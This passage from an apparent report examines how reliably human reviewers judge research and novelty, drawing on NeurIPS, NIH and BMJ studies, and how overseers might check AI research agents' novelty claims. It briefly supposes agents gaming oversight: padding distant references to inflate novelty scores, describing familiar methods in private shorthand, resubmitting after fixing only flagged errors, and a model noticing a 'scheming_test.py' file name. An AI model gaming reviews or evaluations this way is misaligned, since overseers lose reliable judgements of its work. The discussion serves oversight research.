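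*When zero may not be zero* offers a partial defence of reviewers' consistency. An earlier mock review found zero agreement, but it included only top-quality proposals, and a narrow range of quality lowers agreement statistics. Suppose merit and reviewer error contribute equally to the variance in scores across all applications, so the intraclass correlation is 0.5. Among the best applications, the variance in merit may be only a tenth as large. If reviewer error stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. Using real reviews from the NIH and another body, the paper finds reliabilities above 0.6 when the full range of applications is included.

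This objection doesn't apply to the main NeurIPS results, since the organisers drew papers at random from all submissions. It does apply to choosing papers for special attention, and it would apply to the leading methods from a run of automated researchers, which may all be about equally good.

### Consistent reviewers can still be wrong

If two committees disagree about whether a proof is valid, one of them is wrong, but they could also agree and both be wrong. For example, Cortes and Lawrence note that committees that accepted papers based on the number of references would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless.

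In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, and much less about the significance of the project. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judged investigators by counting past grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but may not be a valid guide to merit.

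Cortes and Lawrence tested reviewers' accuracy by comparing their scores with citations over the following seven years. Among the accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. The narrow range of scores among accepted papers may partly explain the difference between the two correlations. Citations are also a poor measure of correctness, since a flawed paper can be influential.

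### How many planted errors do reviewers find?

Planted errors test accuracy more directly. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and two colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to the number found. Smith (1997), writing in *Peer review* as editor of the *BMJ*, adds that nobody found more than five and that 16% of reviewers found none.

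Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training would help reviewers. They took three published papers about randomised trials and added nine major and five minor errors to each. About 600 *BMJ* reviewers agreed to take part. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%.

One group then attended a full day of training, another received a self-teaching package, and a third had no training. On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors, the group trained in person found 2.96, and the untrained group found 2.13. The trained reviewers therefore found about one more of the nine errors. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

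Other attempts to train reviewers have had similarly modest results. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four trials with 616 reviewers, including the one above, and finds no effect on the quality of their reports, although results varied a lot between trials. Giving reviewers a more specific task may work better. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers who had trained with an online checklist were better than journals' usual process at spotting inadequate reporting in clinical trials. But faulty reasoning is much harder to define in a checklist than inadequate reporting.

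Reviewers in the training study often reached the right verdict even though they missed most errors. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained group recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the correct decision. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, so the detection rates could understate their ability to find errors. But the study included no sound papers, so it can't provide a false-positive rate.

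A correct rejection is enough for a journal that only has to decide what to print, but it is less useful when the author is an AI agent that can quickly revise and resubmit, as Chen and colleagues' agents could. If a reviewer lists only three of a paper's nine errors, the agent can fix those three and resubmit a paper that looks better but still contains the other six.

### What extra reviewers can fix

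Adding reviewers helps when their mistakes differ. Suppose that each score is the sum of a paper's merit and an error peculiar to that reviewer. When several people score the same paper, their errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula describes how quickly this happens:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two individual reviewers' scores, and k is the number of reviewers on a panel. R is the reliability of the panel's average score, which is the expected correlation between that average and the average of another panel of the same size.

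If r is 0.3, merit accounts for three parts in ten of the variation in a single score and individual error for the other seven. Averaging three reviewers' scores divides the error by three, to 2.33 parts, so R is 3/5.33, or 0.56. With ten reviewers, the error falls to 0.7 parts and R is 3/3.7, or 0.81.

An r of 0.3 is a reasonable guess for machine learning. In the 2014 experiment, the average scores from the two committees had a correlation of 0.55. If each committee had three reviewers, the formula gives an r of 0.29. Agreement on grants is often lower, with *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* citing several estimates of around 0.2 for a single reviewer, though also two that are higher. Forscher and colleagues estimated that three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.2, which implies an r of about 0.08:

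| Number of reviewers | Reliability if r = 0.3 | Reliability if r = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Panels of this size would be expensive for AI-generated research. If ten people each spent an hour on every method from the deception run, the reviews would cost about $225,000 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. The model usage for the run cost at most about $1,000.

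### What extra reviewers cannot fix

The formula treats everything reviewers agree on as merit. But reviewers may share a mistake, such as trusting a popular benchmark that doesn't measure what they think it does. Suppose only two of the three shared parts in the example are merit, and the third is an error all the reviewers make. The correlation between two reviewers is still 0.3, and the reliability of ten reviewers is still 0.81. But merit now accounts for only 2/3.7, or 54%, of the variation in their average score. Adding more reviewers would bring reliability closer to 1, but merit's share would never exceed two-thirds, because averaging removes individual errors and not the shared one. Agreement between reviewers can't reveal the shared error, because they would agree just as much if the third part were merit.

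The same thing can happen when reviewers search for errors. If each reviewer has an independent 25% chance of noticing any given error, at least one of three reviewers will notice it 58% of the time, and at least one of ten will 94% of the time. But a 25% average could also mean that reviewers notice half of the errors 50% of the time and never notice the rest. Three reviewers would then find 44% of all the errors, and ten would find just under 50%, so adding more reviewers would uncover almost nothing new.

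Real errors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that biased randomisation was the easiest error to spot in all three test papers. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, about double the average detection rate for major errors. Other errors must therefore have been much harder to see. Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of reporting an error in a sound paper, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is 65%. (Reviewers who are copies of the same language model may share even more of their mistakes.)

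### When disagreement is legitimate

Reviewers can disagree without anyone being wrong. *Registered report protocol*, the plan for a large study of grant reviews, points out that no reviewer knows a whole field, so funders may want reviewers who notice different things. A statistician and a biologist who score the same proposal differently may each be right about their part of it. One reviewer may also prefer a careful test of a known method, while another prefers a rough version of a new one. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside the 2021 experiment, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

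Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to remove subjectivity from reviewing. They argue that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary. A good paper that one committee misunderstands can then be accepted by another, whereas a consistent prejudice would exclude it everywhere.

However, expertise doesn't seem to explain much of the measured disagreement between reviewers. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined factors including reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, and found that most of the effects on agreement were small. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* also finds that pairs of more expert reviewers agreed no better than less expert pairs about which applications deserved funding. These studies use broad measures that may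 miss relevant differences, such as whether a reviewer has used the method in question. But their findings give little reason to assume that when reviewers disagree, each knows something the other doesn't.

The defence is also much stronger for questions on which people can reasonably differ, such as whether a result is important or which of two good papers deserves a place. If two reviewers disagree about whether a proof contains a mistake or whether an earlier paper describes the same method, one of them is wrong. A single overall score mixes these questions together. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring rigour, originality, clarity and significance separately, which would at least show what reviewers disagree about.

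### What carries over to alignment

None of these experiments was about alignment research. The NeurIPS results are probably the most relevant, because alignment researchers submit papers to the same kind of conference. The medical studies are less similar, but in one way they were an easier test, because randomised trials have well-established rules and biased randomisation is a textbook mistake. Reviewers still missed most of the planted errors. Alignment researchers have fewer agreed methods, and no standard checklist would have prompted a reviewer to ask whether a model could read the file name "scheming_test.py". However, reviewers of alignment research could often rerun an experiment, while medical reviewers can't repeat a clinical trial.

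Reviewers will probably disagree most about what a result means for the safety of a real system. The closest comparison in the grant studies is rating a project's significance, for which Forscher and colleagues estimated that even a reliability of 0.5 would require 17 to 21 reviewers. That many qualified reviewers would be hard to find in a young field, and they may have learned from the same papers and use the same benchmarks. Their errors could therefore be more alike than those of reviewers in a larger, older field, though nobody has measured this.

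Such shared errors make a fuzzy task hard to supervise. Planted errors can help measure them, but only for the kinds of mistake that somebody has already thought of.

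## Do human reviewers penalise new ideas?

Distrust of unfamiliar ideas may be one of the mistakes reviewers share. Scientists often complain of this, but Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, point out that case studies tend to focus on times when peer review failed to value new work, and leave out the new ideas that reviewers accepted. Results from broader studies are mixed. Reviewers seem to mark down the most novel research proposals, while journals accept novel papers more often than ordinary ones.

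### Scores for untested ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for new ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. The organisers recruited 142 of the school's researchers and gave each one 15 randomly chosen proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

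A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from a standard medical vocabulary, about 12 on average. Boudreau and colleagues then ranked the proposals by novelty, measured as the share of a proposal's term pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million medical articles. The expected score fell by 2.67 points, about one standard deviation, from the least to the most novel proposal. Nearly all of the fall came from the most novel fifth. At low levels of novelty, scores rose as proposals became more novel.

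This estimate is less certain than it looks. The organisers assigned evaluators at random but had no control over how novel each proposal was, so they had to adjust for its topic, format and author. Without the adjustments, the fall was only 0.25 points and could easily have been due to chance. The necessary data existed only for proposals from inside the school, which left 689 scores for at most 72 proposals. All the scores for a proposal share the same level of novelty, so the effective sample size for this question is closer to 72 than to 689. Boudreau and colleagues also accept that very novel proposals may be less promising on average, in which case the low scores were fair.

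Random assignment gives firmer support to Boudreau and colleagues' other main result, that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists simply notice more faults. A harsh score from a specialist is therefore not in itself a sign of hostility to new ideas.

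### What happens to finished papers

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, looked at 661,643 research articles from 2001 and followed their citations for 15 years. They measured novelty by the journals that each article cites. A pair of journals counts as new if no article since 1980 had cited both, and it counts for more if the two journals belong to distant areas of research:

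novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals)

Their worked example is a 2004 paper describing a tissue-slicing machine placed inside an electron microscope so that researchers could trace the connections between brain cells. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. The new pairs scored 5.79 in total, an average of 0.64 each, which put the paper in the top 1% of its field.

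Most articles (89%) contained no new pair. Compared with those, the most novel 1% in each field appeared in journals with a 17% lower Impact Factor (the average number of citations a journal's recent papers receive in a year). This result also depends on adjusting for field and the numbers of authors and references. Without those adjustments, the average Impact Factor was higher for novel papers.

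In the first two years, the highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the 1% most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and after 15 years their odds were 57% higher. Their advantage came from citations in other fields, since they did no better than ordinary papers in their own. They also had 15% higher odds of ending up in the least-cited tenth.

Wang and colleagues studied only published papers, so they could not tell whether leading journals had rejected good new work. A novel paper may appear in a lesser journal because a leading one rejected it or because its authors never submitted it to one.

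Teplitskiy and colleagues studied the submissions themselves, using 27,323 manuscripts sent to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 physics journals. They too used pairs of cited journals, but measured how rare each pair was compared with a random reshuffling of citations. They scored a paper's novelty by its most unusual pairs and its conventionality by its typical ones.

The journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. The most conventional fifth had a larger advantage over the least conventional fifth, at 19.9 points. The papers that did best generally had a few unusual combinations in an otherwise familiar set of references.

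Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Reviewers' recommendations had little to do with novelty overall. Among papers that reviewers rated equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell*, the difference was 18.1 percentage points.

The main weakness is that manuscripts never published anywhere usually dropped out of the data, because Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from the published version in most cases. Suppose a journal accepts 30 of 100 novel papers and 30 of 100 ordinary ones. If 20 of the rejected novel papers and 40 of the rejected ordinary ones later appear elsewhere, the measured acceptance rates will be 60% and 43%, although the journal accepted both groups at the same rate. The researchers had the original manuscripts for some *Cell* submissions, and novelty still predicted acceptance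 among these, which makes a severe distortion less likely.

Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) reports that journals also take longer to accept more novel papers, based on about 700,000 publications.

### What the measures miss

Measures of novelty based on citations or keywords can miss a new idea, because a researcher can build a new argument entirely from familiar sources. For example, a paper could present the agent's method from the deception study, with its pairs of true and false statements, and cite only machine-learning conferences. A measure based on pairs of cited journals would rate it as ordinary. Alignment researchers cite preprints and a handful of conferences, so there would be few journal pairs to analyse.

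A single odd reference can also have a large effect. All nine new pairs in the microscope example involved one journal, *Nature Materials*, so the paper would have scored zero without it. An AI agent rewarded for a high score could just add references from distant fields. Wang and colleagues tried to exclude trivial combinations by counting a new pair only if other papers used it again within three years, though their results were similar without this condition. With the condition, the score can't be calculated for a paper that has just come out.

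Keyword measures can also miss a new concept because a fixed vocabulary has no term for it, or score a pointless combination of terms as novel because nobody has used them together before. Neither kind of measure involves searching for an earlier paper with the same idea. Both are useful for comparing how reviewers treat thousands of papers, but they cannot confirm that any one paper is new.

They also don't record what the reviewer already knows. *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* finds a bias against ideas unfamiliar to the person judging them, separate from the ideas' quality and objective novelty. This bias could affect an old idea from another field as much as a new one.

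### Why the studies disagree

The most convincing explanation is that a finished paper contains results and a proposal does not. Teplitskiy and colleagues draw on a theoretical model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which unbiased reviewers who value surprising ideas still reject them at the proposal stage. An idea can only surprise people who thought it was probably wrong, and its author does not yet have results to change their minds.

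Suppose reviewers give a familiar idea a 60% chance of being true and a surprising one 10%. At the proposal stage, the familiar idea is the better bet. Then each team reports an experiment whose result is 20 times more likely if its idea is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the familiar idea rise from 1.5 to 30, a probability of 97%. The odds on the surprising one rise from 1/9 to 20/9, a probability of 69%. The paper on the surprising idea raises reviewers' confidence by 59 percentage points, compared with 37 for the other paper, so a journal that wants to publish discoveries has reason to prefer it. But the surprising idea still has a 31% chance of being false, about ten times that of the familiar one.

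Grant renewals fall between proposals and papers, because the applicant already has results from the first round of funding. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* More novel grants were more likely to be renewed, which is consistent with the idea that results make reviewers more receptive to novelty, but riskier grants were less likely to be renewed. The riskiest tenth won renewal between 4.0 and 11.1 percentage points less often than the safest tenth, depending on how risk was measured (for instance, by extreme outcomes or by a move away from the scientist's earlier work). Some of what looks like dislike of new ideas may therefore be dislike of risk. The study covered only projects that had already won a first grant, so the penalty among all applicants could be larger.

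The degree of novelty probably matters too. *Evaluating Novelty (2017)* argues that organisations prefer to fund research projects of intermediate novelty, which fits the rise and fall in the medical school's scores. This preference could also help reconcile the two studies of papers. Only 11% of the articles that Wang and colleagues examined had any new pair, so the most novel fifth in the journal study probably included many papers that were merely unusual. Journals could welcome those papers and still resist the most novel 1%.

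Differences between fields explain less. The medical school's evaluators and *Cell*'s editors both worked in the life sciences, yet the evaluators marked down extreme novelty and the editors favoured it. Fields do vary somewhat, since reviewers for the physics journals preferred novel papers by 5.8 points. Several of Wang and colleagues' results did not hold in the social sciences and humanities, though their database covers those fields poorly. None of these studies examined alignment research, and none showed the same reviewers an idea both before and after its results, which would be the most direct test.

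### How disagreement can count against a new idea

Even unbiased reviewers could put a new idea at a disadvantage if they disagree about it more than about a familiar one. The University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* summarises five studies of this effect by Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot. Festival audiences differed more in their ratings of unconventional films. Participants also differed more about the 250 most novel business pitches from a television programme than about the 250 least novel. People took the mixed opinions as a bad sign and withdrew support.

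Johnson and Proudfoot think people judging a new idea lack common reference points and fall back on their own experience. Johnson saw this as a soldier in Afghanistan, when he proposed that troops leave their armoured vehicles to look for buried bombs. Some colleagues called the plan brilliant and others thought it suicidal. Some of them were judging by their experience in Iraq, where the bombs were different and the plan would have been terrible.

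Research reviewers may not behave like film audiences. Boudreau and colleagues and Teplitskiy and colleagues both looked for greater disagreement about novel work and found none. But when reviewers do disagree, the rule for combining their opinions can decide the outcome. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 9, where 9 is best, and a score of 6 or more counts as approval:

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Approvals |
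|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 5 of 5 |
| Disputed | 9, 9, 8, 5, 4 | 7 | 3 of 5 |

The two proposals tie on average score, and both pass a majority vote. If every reviewer must approve, the disputed one fails, although two reviewers gave it the highest possible score.

The NIH ranks proposals mainly by average score. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between real project abstracts with invented review scores. The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for one extra unit of variance. At that rate, the disputed proposal, whose scores have a variance of 4.4, would rank equally with an undisputed proposal that averaged 7.44. Researchers who knew the subject best were the most willing to back disputed projects. The experiment measured only preferences and did not test whether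 disputed projects turn out better.

Requiring unanimity also becomes harsher as a panel grows. If each reviewer independently has a 90% chance of approving a familiar proposal and a 75% chance of approving a disputed one, all three members of a panel will approve the familiar proposal 73% of the time and the disputed one 42% of the time. With ten reviewers, those figures fall to 35% and 6%. Adding reviewers makes an average score more reliable, but when approval must be unanimous, it mostly gives new work more chances to be rejected.

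One reviewer should be enough to veto a paper over an error that others can confirm. If she shows that an agent trained its model on the test questions, four favourable reviews do not outweigh that. A veto makes much less sense when she only doubts that the idea is promising.

### Mistakes in both directions

An overseer of AARs is most likely to reject sound but unfamiliar work before any results exist, when choosing which of the agents' ideas to pursue. For outcome-gradable tasks, the overseer can often avoid this cheaply by testing the idea. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs a few dollars an hour, so running a disputed experiment may cost less than convening a panel to discuss it. Conceptual research can't be settled this way, and waiting for its value to become clear is not much help either. The novel papers that Wang and colleagues followed took about four years to pull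 ahead, while a developer deciding whether to release a model may have weeks.

Wang and colleagues warn against relying on reviewers from a single discipline, because much of the recognition for those papers came from other fields. But the medical school's more distant evaluators were more generous, perhaps because they missed faults. Outsiders are therefore more useful alongside specialists than in place of them.

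The opposite mistake is to accept work because it looks original. As in the example with two ideas, an overseer who picks the most surprising results from a large batch will tend to pick ones that are more likely to be false. Agents can also make ordinary work look new without meaning to. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a familiar method described in private shorthand, like that of the Arcadia Impact agents, may take it for a discovery. If developers reward agents for originality, the agents will have a reason to write this way.

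Reviewers' sense of what is original may change as they read more AI-generated research. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation (2025)* cites evidence that exposure to AI-generated material alters people's standards, and that the same person may score identical text differently on a second reading. An idea that seemed striking among the first ten papers could look routine after a thousand, so an overseer who compares originality scores from different months may mistake a change in reviewers' standards for a change in the originality of the research.

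## How can a claim of novelty be tested?

Reviewers' sense of originality can drift, so a novelty claim needs a more reliable test. The obvious test is to look for earlier work that contains the same idea. A checker first has to establish exactly what is being claimed, because people use "new" to mean several different things.

### Four meanings of "new"

A method that a researcher works out unaided is new to her, even if someone else has already published it. Working it out is evidence of her ability, but it adds nothing to the field. Even this weaker kind of novelty is hard to establish for an AI agent, because the earlier paper may have been in its training data and a reader can't easily tell invention from recall.

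A novelty claim in a paper normally means that the idea is new to the literature, but reviewers can confuse this with the idea being new to them. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a protein-design paper that used a recombination technique. Reviewers who knew the field's history recognised the technique from earlier work, while the others thought it was new.

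The only new thing about much research is how it combines familiar parts. This can be a real contribution, as long as the authors say where the parts came from.

A paper can also be new in wording but not in substance. Suppose a published method trains a model to give the same answer with and without pressure from the user, and an agent later describes it as "pressure-invariant belief reporting". A search for the agent's phrase will find nothing, but the substance is the same because the method still does the same thing, using the same data and rewarding the same behavior in training.

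### What a clean search is worth

A search can refute a claim of novelty but never prove it, because the search may miss an earlier paper with the same idea, or the checker may not recognise that the idea is the same. The more often either happens, the weaker the evidence of novelty when a search finds nothing.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 papers repeat earlier work. A search turns up the source for 15 of them, and the checker recognises 12 of those as repeats. If there are no false alarms, 88 papers pass, and eight of those (9%) are not new, so the check has roughly halved the original 20% risk. If, with a less thorough search, the checker identifies only six of the 20, then 14 of the 94 papers that pass (15%) are not new, which is only a small improvement. "We found no earlier work" therefore means very little unless the checker also says where they looked.

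### Looking for the closest earlier work

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the claimed contribution in a sentence or two that describe what the method does, leaving out its name and its results. If the paper makes several claims, list them separately.
2. Search under several descriptions, including the problem, the mechanism and the names that neighbouring fields use for it. Follow the references in each relevant paper, and look at later papers that cite it.
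3. Compare mechanisms rather than vocabulary. It helps to ask whether swapping one method's code for the other's would change what the model learns from.
4. Identify the closest earlier work and state exactly what the new paper adds to it.
5. Record the queries, databases, dates and papers read, so that someone else can extend the search.

Afzal and colleagues built a system that automates much of this for conference submissions. It extracts a paper's title, abstract and reference list, along with the sentences that cite other work. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then writes five keyword queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. The system adds the papers the submission cites to the search results and discards anything published after the submission.

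To rank these papers, the system converts each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. A language model then reorders the papers by how closely their problems, methods and novelty claims match the submission's. The system keeps the top 20 and summarises each paper's methods, problems, datasets, results, evaluation and novelty claims from its title, abstract and introduction. Finally, GPT-4.1 compares each claimed contribution with the most similar earlier work and writes a paragraph. It is instructed to separate the differences the authors assert from those it can verify independently.

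The system relies heavily on a submission's reference list to find related work. In a test on 100 submissions, keyword searches alone recovered only 32% of the ten papers that the full system ranked highest, though those ten may not include the true closest paper. The system would probably do worse with an agent that doesn't cite the relevant work.

### How well the system agrees with reviewers

Afzal and colleagues tested the system on 182 submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which they chose because the reviews discussed novelty at length. The system reached the same conclusion about novelty as a human reviewer 75.3% of the time, while two human reviewers of the same paper agreed 62.8% of the time.

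These results do not show that the system judges novelty better than people do. The researchers tested it on the same 182 papers they had used to work out how reviewers reason and to design the prompts, so this was not a held-out test. The system ran on GPT-4.1, which also rewrote the human comments into a standard form and judged whether the system's assessments matched them. In addition, an assessment that covers many aspects of a paper can partly agree with two reviewers who focused on different things and disagree with each other.

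A smaller human comparison is more reassuring. Three doctoral students compared the system's assessments with a human reviewer's. They preferred the system's 36% of the time and judged the two tied 41% of the time, but they agreed only modestly with one another.

The system was also more favourable than the human reviewer in 16.3% of cases and less favourable in only 3.0%. Being too favourable is the more worrying error for a tool that has to catch recycled work. None of these tests measured how often the system found an earlier paper that truly anticipated the submission, which is what someone checking novelty most needs to know.

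Most of the improvement came from the instructions. Agreement on conclusions rose from 24.7% with a simple prompt to 71.5% with instructions based on how reviewers work. Telling a checker exactly what to compare seems to matter more than using a more elaborate system.

### Checking one agent's method

The deception method from the opening section is useful for practice. The agent named it "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", a phrase unlikely to appear in any earlier paper. Described without that name, the method combines consistency training (teaching the model to keep its neutral answer under pressure), the matched pairs of true and false statements, and harmless format instructions that the model learns to obey.

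The agent cited earlier work on consistency training rather than presenting it as its own invention, but it missed what may be the closest paper. The best human proposal for the same fault, which Chen and colleagues print alongside the agent's write-up, cites a 2025 preprint by Irpan and colleagues, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. According to the proposal, Irpan and colleagues had already trained the same model, Gemma-2-2B, on its own answers to clean prompts. Its score for avoiding sycophancy rose from 48.9 to about 62. The study's rules required at least five references and the agent supplied seven, so counting references would not have revealed the omission.

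The matched pairs are the part most likely to be new. A checker should search for "counterfactual data augmentation", an established name for training on near-identical examples that differ only in the feature that should decide the answer. That search would show that the general technique is old and narrow the claim to using it within consistency training to make a model honest. Neither write-up describes an earlier paper that does this, but two reading lists are not a thorough search, and a checker would also need to look at work on questions with false premises.

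The human proposal also included true premises, for the same reason. It wasn't published earlier, so it can't refute the agent's claim, but it does suggest that an experienced researcher might well think of the safeguard. In its own write-up, the agent compares the format instructions to a 2024 paper on teaching models which instructions take priority.

The method is therefore at most a new combination of existing elements. Chen and colleagues rate how dissimilar an idea is to existing literature on a scale from 1 to 100. A combination that no single earlier method contains belongs between 41 and 60, and a close variant of a published method belongs between 21 and 40. If further searches found nothing, a score at the lower end of the 41–60 band would seem fair.

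### How new are AI-generated ideas?

The best-known evidence, a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, is now mostly of historical interest. It was a blind comparison of research ideas with more than 100 specialists in natural-language processing. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), the reviewers saw human ideas, AI ideas chosen by a program and AI ideas re-ranked by a person, on seven topics related to prompting. They rated the AI ideas as more novel. The difference in feasibility was not statistically significant, although summaries of the study often say that the AI ideas were less feasible.

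*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) reports a follow-up study in which researchers carried out both sets of ideas, and the AI ideas then scored lower than the human ones. High novelty scores at the proposal stage were a poor guide to the value of the finished research.

They may also have been a poor guide to novelty. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The documents were 36 new proposals made with Si's code, four that Si's team had published as examples, and ten papers by the AI Scientist, a system that writes complete papers. For 12 of the 50 (24%), an expert found that the method was copied or substantially borrowed from earlier work without credit, and the original authors confirmed it. Including cases where the original authors could not be reached, the total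 was 18 (36%).

Of the 12 confirmed cases, seven matched one or two earlier papers step by step. The other five mixed parts of two or three papers, so the combinations might still have been new, though the sources should have been credited. Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is probably higher, because the experts had limited time. But the experts did not examine any human proposals with the same suspicion, so the study can't show that AI systems borrow more than people do. It does show how much the question put to reviewers matters, since Si's reviewers judged how novel an idea seemed, while these experts looked for its source.

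Those proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs of ideas without knowing their origin. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated ICLR 2026 paper and the other from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the AI ideas novel. The comparison deliberately favored the humans, since the model had a single attempt, no access to the literature and no instruction beyond a research area. The result is therefore weak evidence of what an agent with a literature review can do.

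In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 ideas from the abstracts of 30 recent papers, then checked whether researchers published anything similar after March 2026, which was later than the model's training data. Another Claude model judged that 407 of the ideas (14%) contained a contribution that appeared in these later papers but in none of the closest earlier ones. So models sometimes propose contributions that researchers later make. The figure is approximate because the judge compared each idea with only eight earlier and eight later papers.

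The automated alignment researchers tended to stay close to known methods. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Both approaches already dominated the literature. This is hardly a failing, since the agents' job was to raise a score, but an overseer should expect most of their output to be variations on published methods.

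### Can a model make the judgement?

A language model could help judge novelty when there are thousands of proposals to check, and many research agents already use one to decide which of their ideas to pursue. Liu and colleagues tested several of these checks by disguising each of 95 recent papers as a new proposal in four different ways. A good check should reject a disguised paper when the original is on the list of earlier work and accept it when the original is removed. It should also accept ideas like the 407 above, though the researchers used only 400 of them.

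| Check | Disguised papers rejected, original on the list (of 380) | Rejected with original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from Si's study | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter from Si's study caught every disguised paper, but only by rejecting nearly everything. Gupta and Pruthi, however, describe a filter from the same study that discarded only about 1% of proposals. That result came from an older model and an open search of the literature, while Liu and colleagues used a newer model and a fixed list of related papers. A check can evidently be far too lenient or far too strict depending on the model and how the related papers are chosen.

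ClaimNov is Liu and colleagues' own system. It splits a proposal into two or three claims and rates how fully each similar earlier claim covers them, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully). It converts each rating to a number e between 0 and 1, sorts these from highest to lowest, and gives each one half the weight of the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

The claim's novelty is 1 minus its coverage. A single exact match should refute the claim completely, but under this formula one exact match and nine unrelated papers give a novelty of 0.5. ClaimNov reduces this problem by giving all the ratings and matching papers to a stronger model, which makes the final decision.

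The opposite rule, rejecting a proposal if any central claim is old, does even more harm. It caught all 380 disguised papers but also rejected 57% of the later-published ideas. A checker that judges each claim separately can report that one part is old without rejecting the rest.

These results are weak evidence of how well a system can search for earlier papers, because Liu and colleagues supplied the list, usually of only 20 papers. Even with these short lists, in 160 cases where a conference reviewer had said that a particular earlier paper already contained one of the contributions, ClaimNov ranked that paper first only 21% of the time. Simply choosing the paper with the most similar embedding found it 37% of the time.

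Sternlicht and colleagues found that models' judgements could also depend on small changes in the prompt's wording. They showed models pairs of ideas and asked which was novel, sometimes mentioning that reviewers at a leading conference had found one novel and the other not. Leaving out that remark changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs in which one idea was AI-generated. In each of those cases, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. All six models in the study predate the latest generation, so newer ones may be more consistent. But the same change helped some models and hurt others, so it is hard to assume that any particular prompt is reliable.

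Giving the models related papers helped less than one might expect. In one case, a model correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel. When it was then given separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. It wrongly treated evidence that the parts were old as evidence that the combination was not novel.

A model's verdict on novelty can be wrong even when its explanation is sensible. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 ideas that experts had rated, and found that the models' reasoning closely resembled the experts' but their verdicts often differed.

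### Does saying "novel" help?

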